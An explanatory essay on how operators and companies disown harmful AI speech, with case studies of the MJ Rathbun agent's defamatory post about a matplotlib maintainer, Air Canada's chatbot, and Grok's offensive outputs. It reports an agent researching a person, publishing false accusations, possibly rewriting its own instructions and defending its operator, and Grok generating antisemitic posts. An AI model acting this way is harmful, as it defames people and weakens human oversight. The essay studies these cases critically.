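# Using AI intermediaries to launder responsibility for harmful speech

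## What does it mean to launder responsibility for speech through an AI?

Laundering responsibility for speech means putting something between oneself and a harmful statement so that other people cannot easily demand an explanation for it. This can be a committee, a press officer, an anonymous pamphlet or an AI intermediary. An AI intermediary is an AI system that operates between the person who started it and the audience, and writes, alters or publishes the statement. The statement may be an accusation, an insult, a lie, incitement, false advice or a fake image of a real person.

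In a hypothetical case, a campaign for mayor rents an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a blog. A staff member types "get people talking about our rival" and goes home. Overnight the agent searches old news stories, writes a post falsely claiming that the rival took a bribe from a building firm, and publishes it. When reporters call, the campaign says that it never asked for the accusation and that the AI came up with it.

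In this example, the campaign is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs a particular agent or automated account. The developer is the company that built the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that rents out the agent under its own name. One company may be both. The platform is the site that hosts the blog, and the target is the rival. A user is a person who prompts an AI system that someone else has deployed, such as a voter who asks a public chatbot whether the rival is corrupt and gets the bribery story in reply. The campaign can blame the deployer, the deployer can blame the developer, the developer can blame the campaign's instruction, and all of them can blame the machine.

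### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a wrong they call agency laundering. A person launders her agency when she obscures her moral responsibility by having a technology or process act in her place, and lets it stop others from demanding an account of what went wrong. The analogy is to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illicit cash with a legal business's takings until the whole sum looks clean.

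This assumes a view of responsibility on which someone is morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty in that area, her action is a key part of the explanation of what happened, and she had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant facts. Other people can then legitimately ask for her reasons and intentions, and laundering blocks that request.

Their model case is a university department chair who wants to abolish "phlogiston studies". She has the power to do it herself but fears the anger of the phlogiston scholars. So she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone, and tells those who complain that the committee decided. From this example Rubel and colleagues draw five conditions. A person launders her agency when:

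1. she is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. she ensures that something else (a process, a person or some other entity) plays a causal part in what happens there;
3. she credits that thing, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality, relevance or reliability;
4. she thereby obscures how far she herself caused the outcome;
5. and, because of this, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

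With speech, an operator is likely to attribute independence to the machine, suggesting that the AI looked into the matter and reached its own view. The chair does much the same when she lets her colleagues think the committee might surprise her.

The paper's clearest corporate example dates from 2017, when ProPublica reporters used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement and found that they could aim it at a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The system flagged the group as too small for an effective purchase and suggested adding others, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica published its findings, the company explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users entered in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that Facebook "never intended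 or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions here. Facebook controlled its advertising platform and had a duty not to help racists find an audience. It let an algorithm generate and suggest the categories. By selling advertisements using them with minimal supervision, Facebook implied that the categories were relevant and acceptable. This drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to build such a system and save money by not hiring people to monitor it. Sandberg's statement about what Facebook intended did not explain that decision.

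Rubel and colleagues hold that a company can launder whatever degree of responsibility it has, even if it broke no other duty. They agree that the users who typed in the words also did wrong, but on their view Facebook could still launder its own share of responsibility, even if it was merely careless. This seems right, and it means that nobody has to plan the laundering in advance. The department chair set up her committee as a sham, whereas Facebook had an ordinary commercial reason to automate its advertising and evaded responsibility only afterwards, in what it told the public.

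Using an algorithm is not wrong in itself. If the chair had appointed a committee because she believes in departmental democracy, knowing that any committee would probably vote her way, she would only have to explain the appointment, and she could. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal. This may be manipulative, but Uber has said openly that it does this to keep them driving, so Rubel and colleagues see no laundering. The app also tells drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares, and the drivers who respond help to make the surge disappear. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of surge fares that "the market is setting the price", although Uber had designed the system. Rubel and colleagues do count that as laundering. By the same test, a campaign has done harm but has not laundered responsibility if it publishes an agent's posts under its own name and, after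 a false one, explains what it told the agent and why nobody checked.

### Real and claimed responsibility gaps

The campaign could also offer the excuse that nobody could have known what the agent would write. Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* treats this kind of excuse as a philosophical problem. People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because that person could control and predict it. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can then predict its behaviour, and Matthias concludes that neither can justly be blamed for it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, retells Matthias's example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day the lift, though working as advertised, leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th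 floor, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly responsible, because the machine was too autonomous for anyone to control or foresee what it did. Löhr points out that there is no gap if somebody is responsible but the public cannot find out who.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but they show how easily a company can claim one. Another of Matthias's examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Suppose the manufacturer never fully tested whether the robot could knock a toddler over. If it then claims a gap because machine learning is opaque and it could not have anticipated the injury, it launders its responsibility by directing attention to the robot's last movement and away from its own decision to sell the robot.

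One could reply to Matthias that whoever chose to release the unpredictable system is responsible for that choice. He partly concedes this, saying that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The concession matters more for speech. An office tower needs lifts, but no campaign needs an agent that publishes accusations at night before anyone has read them, and having a person read the drafts is safer and takes little effort. Although nobody could have predicted the details about the building firm and the bribe, anyone could foresee that an agent told to stir up talk about an opponent might publish something damaging and false. Rubel and colleagues tie responsibility to what a party could reasonably have found out, as well as to what it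 knew.

The reply has limits, because answering for an agent's release is not the same as answering for its lie as if one had written it. Even a careful operator may also meet an output that no reasonable test would have revealed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe cases in which nobody is left to ask, such as an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They also warn that living owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee a particular decision. The owner's death leaves something close to a real gap in responsibility, but a living owner's argument is only a claim, which others can check against the instructions, the tests and the warnings.

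### Who is speaking?

Lifts and toys cause harm by moving or failing to move, but the campaign's agent made a statement, and statements carry obligations of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares theories on which a speaker who asserts something commits herself to the claim's being true. In the version associated with C. S. Peirce, she becomes liable if the claim is false. In the version associated with Robert Brandom, which Shapiro prefers, she must defend the claim when someone challenges it.

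Löhr adds that a speaker makes this commitment to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend the truth and a good reason for having said it. The target of a public accusation can also ask the speaker to prove it, retract it or apologise. After the bribery post, the readers and the rival all have a complaint but no obvious person to take it to.

People have long spoken through others, and Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains how this works. In March 2017 Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial committed Obama as if he had made it himself. This requires the principal (the person on whose behalf the spokesperson talks) to authorise the spokesperson, and the audience to understand the arrangement and know who the spokesperson is. If the principal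 knows the statement is false, the principal has lied, not the spokesperson.

Ludwig's discussion of loose instructions is directly relevant to the campaign. A spokesperson who may choose her own words commits the principal to the gist of what she says, but not to every detail. He can disown anything she says that exceeds her authority or is more specific than what he intended. When Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, said in April 2017 that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, people did not take the administration to hold that view. The vaguer the instruction, the more a principal can disown, and Ludwig remarks that principals find this useful because it lets them edit the record afterwards. But if a principal knows what his spokesperson has said and has had the chance to disown it, his silence may well count as endorsement.

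Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can act as a spokesperson. Löhr quotes several who think it can speak on behalf of people or companies, who then bear the responsibility. Two of them, Green and Michel, assign it to the engineers who designed the system, which suits a simple voice assistant better than an agent given its goal by a campaign. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, sets a stricter test. A proxy must itself be an agent, capable of acting intentionally, which an AI system may not be. People also cannot authorise a proxy to do what they have no right to do themselves, which rules out malicious lies.

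An operator does not escape responsibility by insisting that the machine was not speaking for him. Garcia-Godinez separates authorship of an act from ownership of its consequences, and gives the example of a dog, which is not its owner's proxy even though the owner may have to pay for the damage it does. By analogy, the operator's denial shows at most that he is not the author of what the machine said, and he may still have to answer for the harm it caused.

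Butlin and Viebahn argue that the chatbots they examined were not speakers in their own right, because a speaker must have something to lose when others stop believing it, and these chatbots had no interests that anyone could damage. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's theory, in which to assert something is to take on a commitment within a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. Fenoglio argues that a language model has no standing in that practice, so accountability stays with the people who endorse and deploy its output. In this view, greater capability does not change who is accountable, though more fluent text makes it easier to forget.

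Löhr disagrees. He imagines "Alexa 2.0", a home assistant that spends a year learning its owner's habits. It says the sun is shining when it is not, or fails to turn on the oven at six. Amazon sold a product that learns, as advertised, so it would be wrong to resent Amazon for each mistake, yet we can only describe what happened by saying that the assistant stated or promised something. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots or admit that they do not really speak. His examples give weaker support for this conclusion when the speech is harmful, because they involve small failures towards a customer who accepted a learning period, and the rival in the mayoral race had accepted nothing of the kind. Löhr also says that the company must answer when its chatbot makes racist or sexist remarks.

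Disowning a machine's statement should also weaken the case for believing it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Once the campaign attributes the bribery story to the AI alone, readers lose whatever reason the post gave them to believe it, though some will still believe it.

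### Four moves, and honest error

The campaign's "get people talking about our rival" is a vague instruction. The staff member wants the effect but leaves the wording, and the risk of falsehood, to the agent. He can then disown the statement without anyone plainly refuting him, because he never asked for a lie in any message. He admits that the agent was his and denies only that he meant it to say that.

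Another method is to hide who runs the machine, so the public has no one to question. A blog might carry an invented byline, or an account might belong to a company with no visible owner. Leibo and colleagues expect some people to conceal their control of agents behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. Money launderers also use shell companies. Somebody is responsible and knows it, even though the arrangement can look like a responsibility gap from outside.

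An operator can also run an AI openly and claim that the AI, not the operator, is the speaker. This fits the five conditions best, because it treats the AI as having a mind of its own. A press officer can serve the same purpose. Ludwig describes Sarah Huckabee Sanders, as a spokesperson for Trump, telling an interviewer that she was "just not buying" Obama's denial about the surveillance, but also that she could not speak for the president on whether he believed the charge. Viewers heard the accusation, and Trump could still say that it was hers. An AI system in her place may become a moral crumple zone, a party that takes the blame for a failure it did not fully control.

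People can also disown real speech by falsely claiming that AI made it. For example, a politician who is recorded insulting voters might say that the recording is a fake. Strictly, this falls outside Rubel, Castro and Pham's definition, because the politician didn't use AI and is only lying about its involvement. It belongs with the other moves because it also leaves a statement that nobody will answer for, and because convincing fakes make the lie plausible, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

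Honest error can produce the same false post as laundering. An agent told to "summarise the rival's voting record, with links" may still invent a bribe. The difference lies in what the people behind the agent did before and after the post. An honest operator has its name on the account and can show the instruction without embarrassment. It admits that it published something false and does not dispute who the speaker was. Similarly, an honest politician who calls a recording fake believes that it is, but can be mistaken. An honest operator may still have been careless, and may owe the target a correction, an apology or money. An operator that starts out honest may also stop being so. If the campaign learns of the false post at nine in the morning and leaves it up until the polls close, by Ludwig's reasoning about silence it has very probably endorsed the post.

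## Who answered when an AI agent attacked a software maintainer?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, and its operator came forward only anonymously. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside contributions go into the software. Shambaugh told the story in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

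### The attack

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer, give it a personality and leave it to work unsupervised. OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open-source models, and Shambaugh points out that no company can shut them all down.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib that it said made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib's maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, and their policy required a person who could show that they understood any new change. Shambaugh had also written up the task as practice for beginners, which took him longer than doing it himself would have. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to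 be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent listed what it did next in its own post, *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made the same kind of improvement himself, including one with a 25% gain. It then published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it on the closed request. In that post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. One of the lessons it recorded afterwards was "Research is weaponizable". The developer Simon Willison noticed the exchange at the time and described the code as clearly AI-generated (Willison, 2026).

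The agent published an apology within days, but the attack stayed online. In his next instalment, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post and readers hadn't seen his account or the full discussion. His estimate is an impression, not a count, but it suggests that some readers will believe a machine's accusation even when no person takes responsibility for it.

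### What the operator did

Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and said they could reply anonymously. Somebody replied anonymously in mid-February, The Decoder reported. Shambaugh published the operator's explanation in *The Operator Came Forward*, the last part of his series. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software.

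The operator had told the agent to find bugs in such software, fix them and submit the fixes. They had also told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything, and to blog frequently so that they could read what it was doing without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said that they had not ordered an attack on Shambaugh or reviewed the post before it went up. Between these two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably with a "not" missing, since the rest of the passage makes little sense without it.

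The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God." The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, to call things out and, under the heading "Don't stand down," not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. The only firm limits were not to "be an asshole" and not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He found no sign of a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, which people often need to make a model misbehave.

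The operator has a partial excuse, because nothing in the file asks the agent to attack anyone. The standing orders are harder to excuse. The agent had been bringing comments to the operator, who could have looked at a dispute before it grew, but the operator told it to stop asking. The operator had also given it a place to publish and encouraged it to publish often. An agent told to push back, with nobody reviewing its posts, was likely to say something unpleasant about somebody. Whether the law counts that as fault is a separate matter.

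The operator did take precautions to protect themselves. They ran the agent on a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, with its own accounts, so that it could not leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several providers. They may have had ordinary technical reasons for this, but it meant that no one company saw everything the agent was doing, and the evidence was spread among them.

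When the agent passed on the hostile reaction to its post, the operator, by their own account, replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to shut it down. By Ludwig's reasoning about silence, leaving the post up that long may count as endorsing it. The operator could say in the first hours that the post was the agent's alone, but that claim was much less convincing by the sixth day.

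### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He did not calculate these figures from a model, and nobody outside can check the operator's account.

Part of the case for autonomy comes from the agent's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh plotted in *Forensics and More Fallout*. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Both the attack, eight hours in, and the apology came during this period. The agent researched and wrote posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have done by hand. Their style was typical of AI, whereas the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also noted that the agent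 made no further attacks, which would be odd for a troll, and that nobody had much reason to expect the post to become famous.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh sees two ways the agent could have become so combative. The operator may have written the personality file more or less as published, in which case the attack was a predictable result of neglect. Phrases such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human. Alternatively, the agent may have rewritten the file, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it as it learns who it is. Many lines look machine-written, and the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator planted some lines and the agent added others.

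The case that the operator directed the attack rests mostly on the fact that nothing rules it out. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours. They stayed anonymous, waited six days and gave what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology. They could also have invented both their story and the file. Wanting attention, or wanting the agent to look more independent than it was, would be a sufficient motive. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists were responsible.

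Shambaugh gives only two reasons to suspect that a human was posing as the agent. No attack of this kind had happened before, and one study had found many humans behind supposed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The evidence against an impostor is much stronger than the evidence on whether the agent acted autonomously or under direction. Round-the-clock activity, speed and AI-sounding prose show that software did the work, but not that nobody asked for it, because an agent told to "write something about this guy" would also work through the night and produce the same sort of prose. The evidence about whether there was such an order comes largely from the operator, or from an agent and a blog that the operator controlled. The operator's copy of the personality file matches the one the agent posted, but this is weak support, since one person could have supplied both. The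 absence of further attacks and the low chance of fame are some evidence of autonomy, which may well be the likelier explanation, but the 75% estimate rests as much on a judgement about a stranger's honesty as on the logs.

### Why the doubt helps the operator

An operator might order an attack, never look at what the agent is doing, or be careful but have an agent that rewrites its own instructions overnight. In all three cases the public sees the same blog post, link on the closed request and GitHub account. The private messages and earlier versions of the personality file would distinguish the cases. Shambaugh asked for the file's history and got one version. The model providers may hold fragments of the messages, but several companies would first have to know that the fragments belonged to the same agent and then pool their records.

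So the operator chooses what information becomes public. Someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to publish a mild personality file, quote a few short messages and express surprise, but a careless person would do the same. Admitting neglect does the operator little harm, and it moves the argument from what the operator wanted to how closely they were watching. The operator's remark that they did not know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to write the post also draws attention away from their intent, because it attributes the decision to the software, much as Rubel and colleagues' department chair attributed a decision to her committee.

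Shambaugh called the choice between bad actors and badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". That is right about the harm, since his reputation suffers equally either way, but less convincing about blame. A person who orders a smear is its author, and most people would judge them more severely than someone who carelessly failed to supervise an agent. As long as nobody can tell which happened, a malicious operator gets the milder judgement.

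The agent also defended its operator. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, it objected to the claim that "the operator is responsible" and asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can switch the agent off, or at least stop it from publishing without approval. The account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Shambaugh warns against reading much into the comment, which was confused and also claimed that the agent had deployed itself, but software can now generate excuses for its owner as readily as it generates attacks.

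In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, uses the case to warn against what he calls "responsibility laundering", the ability to say that the bot did it. He fears that granting AI systems legal personhood would make this excuse official. He would ask who authorised the agent, what it was allowed to do and who could have stopped it. MJ Rathbun's operator authorised the agent and could have stopped it, but the public does not know the operator's name.

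The anonymity probably protected the operator more than the doubt did. By contrast, the publisher of another false account that week was known. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh and attributed to him quotations that AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement, and Shambaugh observes that they knew whom to be unhappy with. He wanted a fuller explanation and could ask the newsroom for one. If the operator had been named, people could likewise have demanded the messages and the file history. GitHub's account rules did not reveal the operator's name, and ways of tying agents to their operators raise problems of their own.

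### How many of Moltbook's agents were really people?

Shambaugh puts the chance of a human impostor at 5%, relying on an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. The 54% figure comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), but there it measures something different.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Some agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, and others published manifestos against humanity, which many people took as signs that machines were developing minds of their own. Li wanted to know how much of this activity was due to humans. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it at other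 times would make those intervals less regular.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average but give a value well above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as "human-influenced", and the rest as mixed.

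The data covered 14 days and 55,932 agents, but only the 9,838 with at least five posts had enough history to classify. Of these, 54.8% were classified as human-influenced, 15.3% as autonomous and 29.9% as mixed. The 54.8% is a share of the more active agents, not of activity on the site, and equals just under a tenth of all agents in the data. Telling a real agent to post right now would affect the timing in the same way as a person posing as a bot, so "human-influenced" does not mean that someone was posing.

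Li had no posts of known origin, so the method could not be tested directly. Signs of human involvement in the content, such as advertising, did not match the timing. The main check was a Moltbook outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. These two statements cannot both support the method in the same way.

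The outage, which Li puts at 44 hours, may also have inflated some agents' scores. Li describes removing only gaps of less than a second, so the outage would count as a gap for any agent that posted before and after it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, except for one 44-hour silence in the middle, would score about 1.1 and be classified as human-influenced. Some of the 54.8% may have been classified that way only because of the outage. Li also acknowledges writing the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

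The evidence that people could pose as agents on Moltbook is firmer. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Li also traced six of the site's most famous themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% after it. Li takes the drop as a sign that people had been driving them, though a joke losing its appeal could cause a similar drop.

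Other researchers have been more cautious about who was writing. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, notes that there was no way to verify whether the content came from autonomous agents rather than humans or simple bots. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which uses data up to October, finds that activity slowly declined after the initial burst and that a significant fraction of registered accounts were inactive or not autonomous.

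None of this establishes who was behind MJ Rathbun, which was active on GitHub at regular intervals. By Li's reasoning, that regularity suggests a machine on a schedule, but Li also accepts that a person can have an agent post whatever they like at regular intervals. It is also unclear how often agents attack people this way. Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's story in November and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, whether directed or unintentional.

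## What happens when a company's chatbot takes the blame?

MJ Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous, but a company can't hide that it runs the chatbot on its own website. To disown what the chatbot says, the company has to argue that the words weren't its own, or that someone or something else caused them. Air Canada tried the first argument before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

### Air Canada's argument

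Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, but wrongly added that a passenger who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept claims after the trip, but Moffatt trusted the chatbot, paid full price and applied for a refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

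In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have freed it from liability for information from its human staff.

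Rivers first considered attribution, or whose statement it was. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. Rivers then considered fault, because Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care over accuracy. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

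This was an easy case. The false statement concerned the airline's own refund policy, the airline's representative had already admitted the error, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Records of careful testing might have helped the airline on the question of fault, but not on whether the chatbot's statements counted as its own. The defamation suits against Google, Meta and OpenAI are harder because the false statements concern third parties.

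### An unauthorised change

Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public on the social network X, has given its owners far more to explain. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok and bought X in March 2025, so the developer, the deployer and the platform had one owner and could not blame each other. (xAI is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.)

In February 2025, users discovered that someone had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The block was in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and reversed the change.

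For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim like others Musk has often shared. When a user asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers. Someone deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI then announced that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Someone had bypassed the company's review process and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

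xAI's statement had only implied that an employee was responsible, but VentureBeat quotes a Grok reply that blamed "some rogue employee at xAI" and added "I didn't do anything". When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the employee was Musk, Grok generated an answer doubting it because the boss would not need to sneak around. Neither reply is evidence, since a chatbot can produce a confident account of an internal investigation without having any information about it.

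xAI was probably right about the mechanism. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely place to look, because editing it is the fastest way to change a bot's output if one doesn't care about side effects. But xAI did not explain who had made the change or why, and Engadget, in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'*, noted that it didn't disclose what had happened to the people involved.

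A company that wants to show an employee acted alone can produce the text of the change, the log of which account made it and the record of how it got past review. It can show these to an outside auditor without naming anyone in public. It would still have to answer for its review process. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given the same explanation for the February incident. After February the company knew that one employee could alter Grok's political answers, so a second such change three months later was at least partly a management failure.

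### A code change

Grok's posts in July 2025 were worse, though xAI explained them in more detail. Musk announced on 4 July that the company had significantly improved Grok. By Tuesday 8 July, it was calling itself "MechaHitler", praising Hitler and posting stereotypes about Jews. It also generated defences of its posts, including that the name was "pure satire". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the behaviour to a weekend update that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction that Tuesday.

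xAI apologised at the end of the week. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it attributed the posts to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares material before it reaches the language model. Outdated code there had made Grok liable to echo other people's posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI also attributed the posts to some of Grok's instructions, which, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), were to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

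xAI's explanation is substantive because it gives a mechanism, says how long the problem lasted and quotes some of the instructions. Other developers can learn from it that a line or two of instructions can have drastic effects. xAI could have gone further by running the old and new code on the same posts and publishing both sets of replies. If the antisemitism disappeared when engineers removed the faulty code and returned when they put it back, few people would doubt that the code caused it.

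However, Michigan Public reports that the "politically incorrect" instruction was added on Sunday and removed on Tuesday, so it was active for at least a day. If those dates are right, the 16-hour update must have been a different change, or only part of what went wrong.

xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is useful to an engineer, but it has little bearing on responsibility, because xAI owned the code as well as the model. The company attributed the instructions to an "unintended action", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Somebody wrote them all the same, and they suited the "edgy" chatbot that Musk had promised since 2023. The result may have been far more extreme than anyone at xAI wanted, but a bot that offended people was part of the plan.

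Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users did provoke it, including neo-Nazi accounts that goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. But how readily a chatbot complies depends on how its developer builds and tests it. Microsoft learned this in 2016, when Twitter users got its chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release.

### The "apology" of January 2026

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. Strangers began replying to women's photographs on X with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in the replies. Some of the pictures sexualised children. Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of such pictures at 23,000 or more in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

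One picture, posted on 28 December, showed two young girls in sexualised clothing. A user later asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok produced a letter addressed to "Dear Community" and signed "Grok". It expressed deep regret, described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the letter and notes that most news sites did not mention that a user had asked for it.

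When prompted for "a defiant non-apology" instead, Grok produced that too. It dismissed the picture as "just pixels" and suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users had the bot rewrite its apology in the voice of the comic Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

News outlets nonetheless reported the apologetic texts as an admission. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, collects the headlines. A Reuters headline began "Grok says safeguard lapses", and Newsweek announced that Grok "Apologizes". CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, a phrase that isn't in the letter and presumably came from another generated reply. The Daily Beast presented the bot's text as the company's confession in an article headlined *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*.

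xAI had confessed to nothing. Reuters asked it for comment and got an automatic reply: "Legacy Media Lies". On 2 January Ars Technica, in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, Musk and X's safety team and found no official acknowledgement. Ars Technica made clear that a user had requested the apology, yet even its report opened by describing the chatbot as having "admitted" making the images.

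Nobody at xAI is known to have authorised the letter, so on Ludwig's account of spokespeople, the letter's statement that the company was reviewing the matter did not commit xAI to anything. The same applies to the defiant letter. Anyone who took xAI's silence as endorsement of the first letter would have to take it as endorsement of the defiant one too. The bot's later output was better evidence of the company's attitude. Days later, Wired counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had published in under five minutes.

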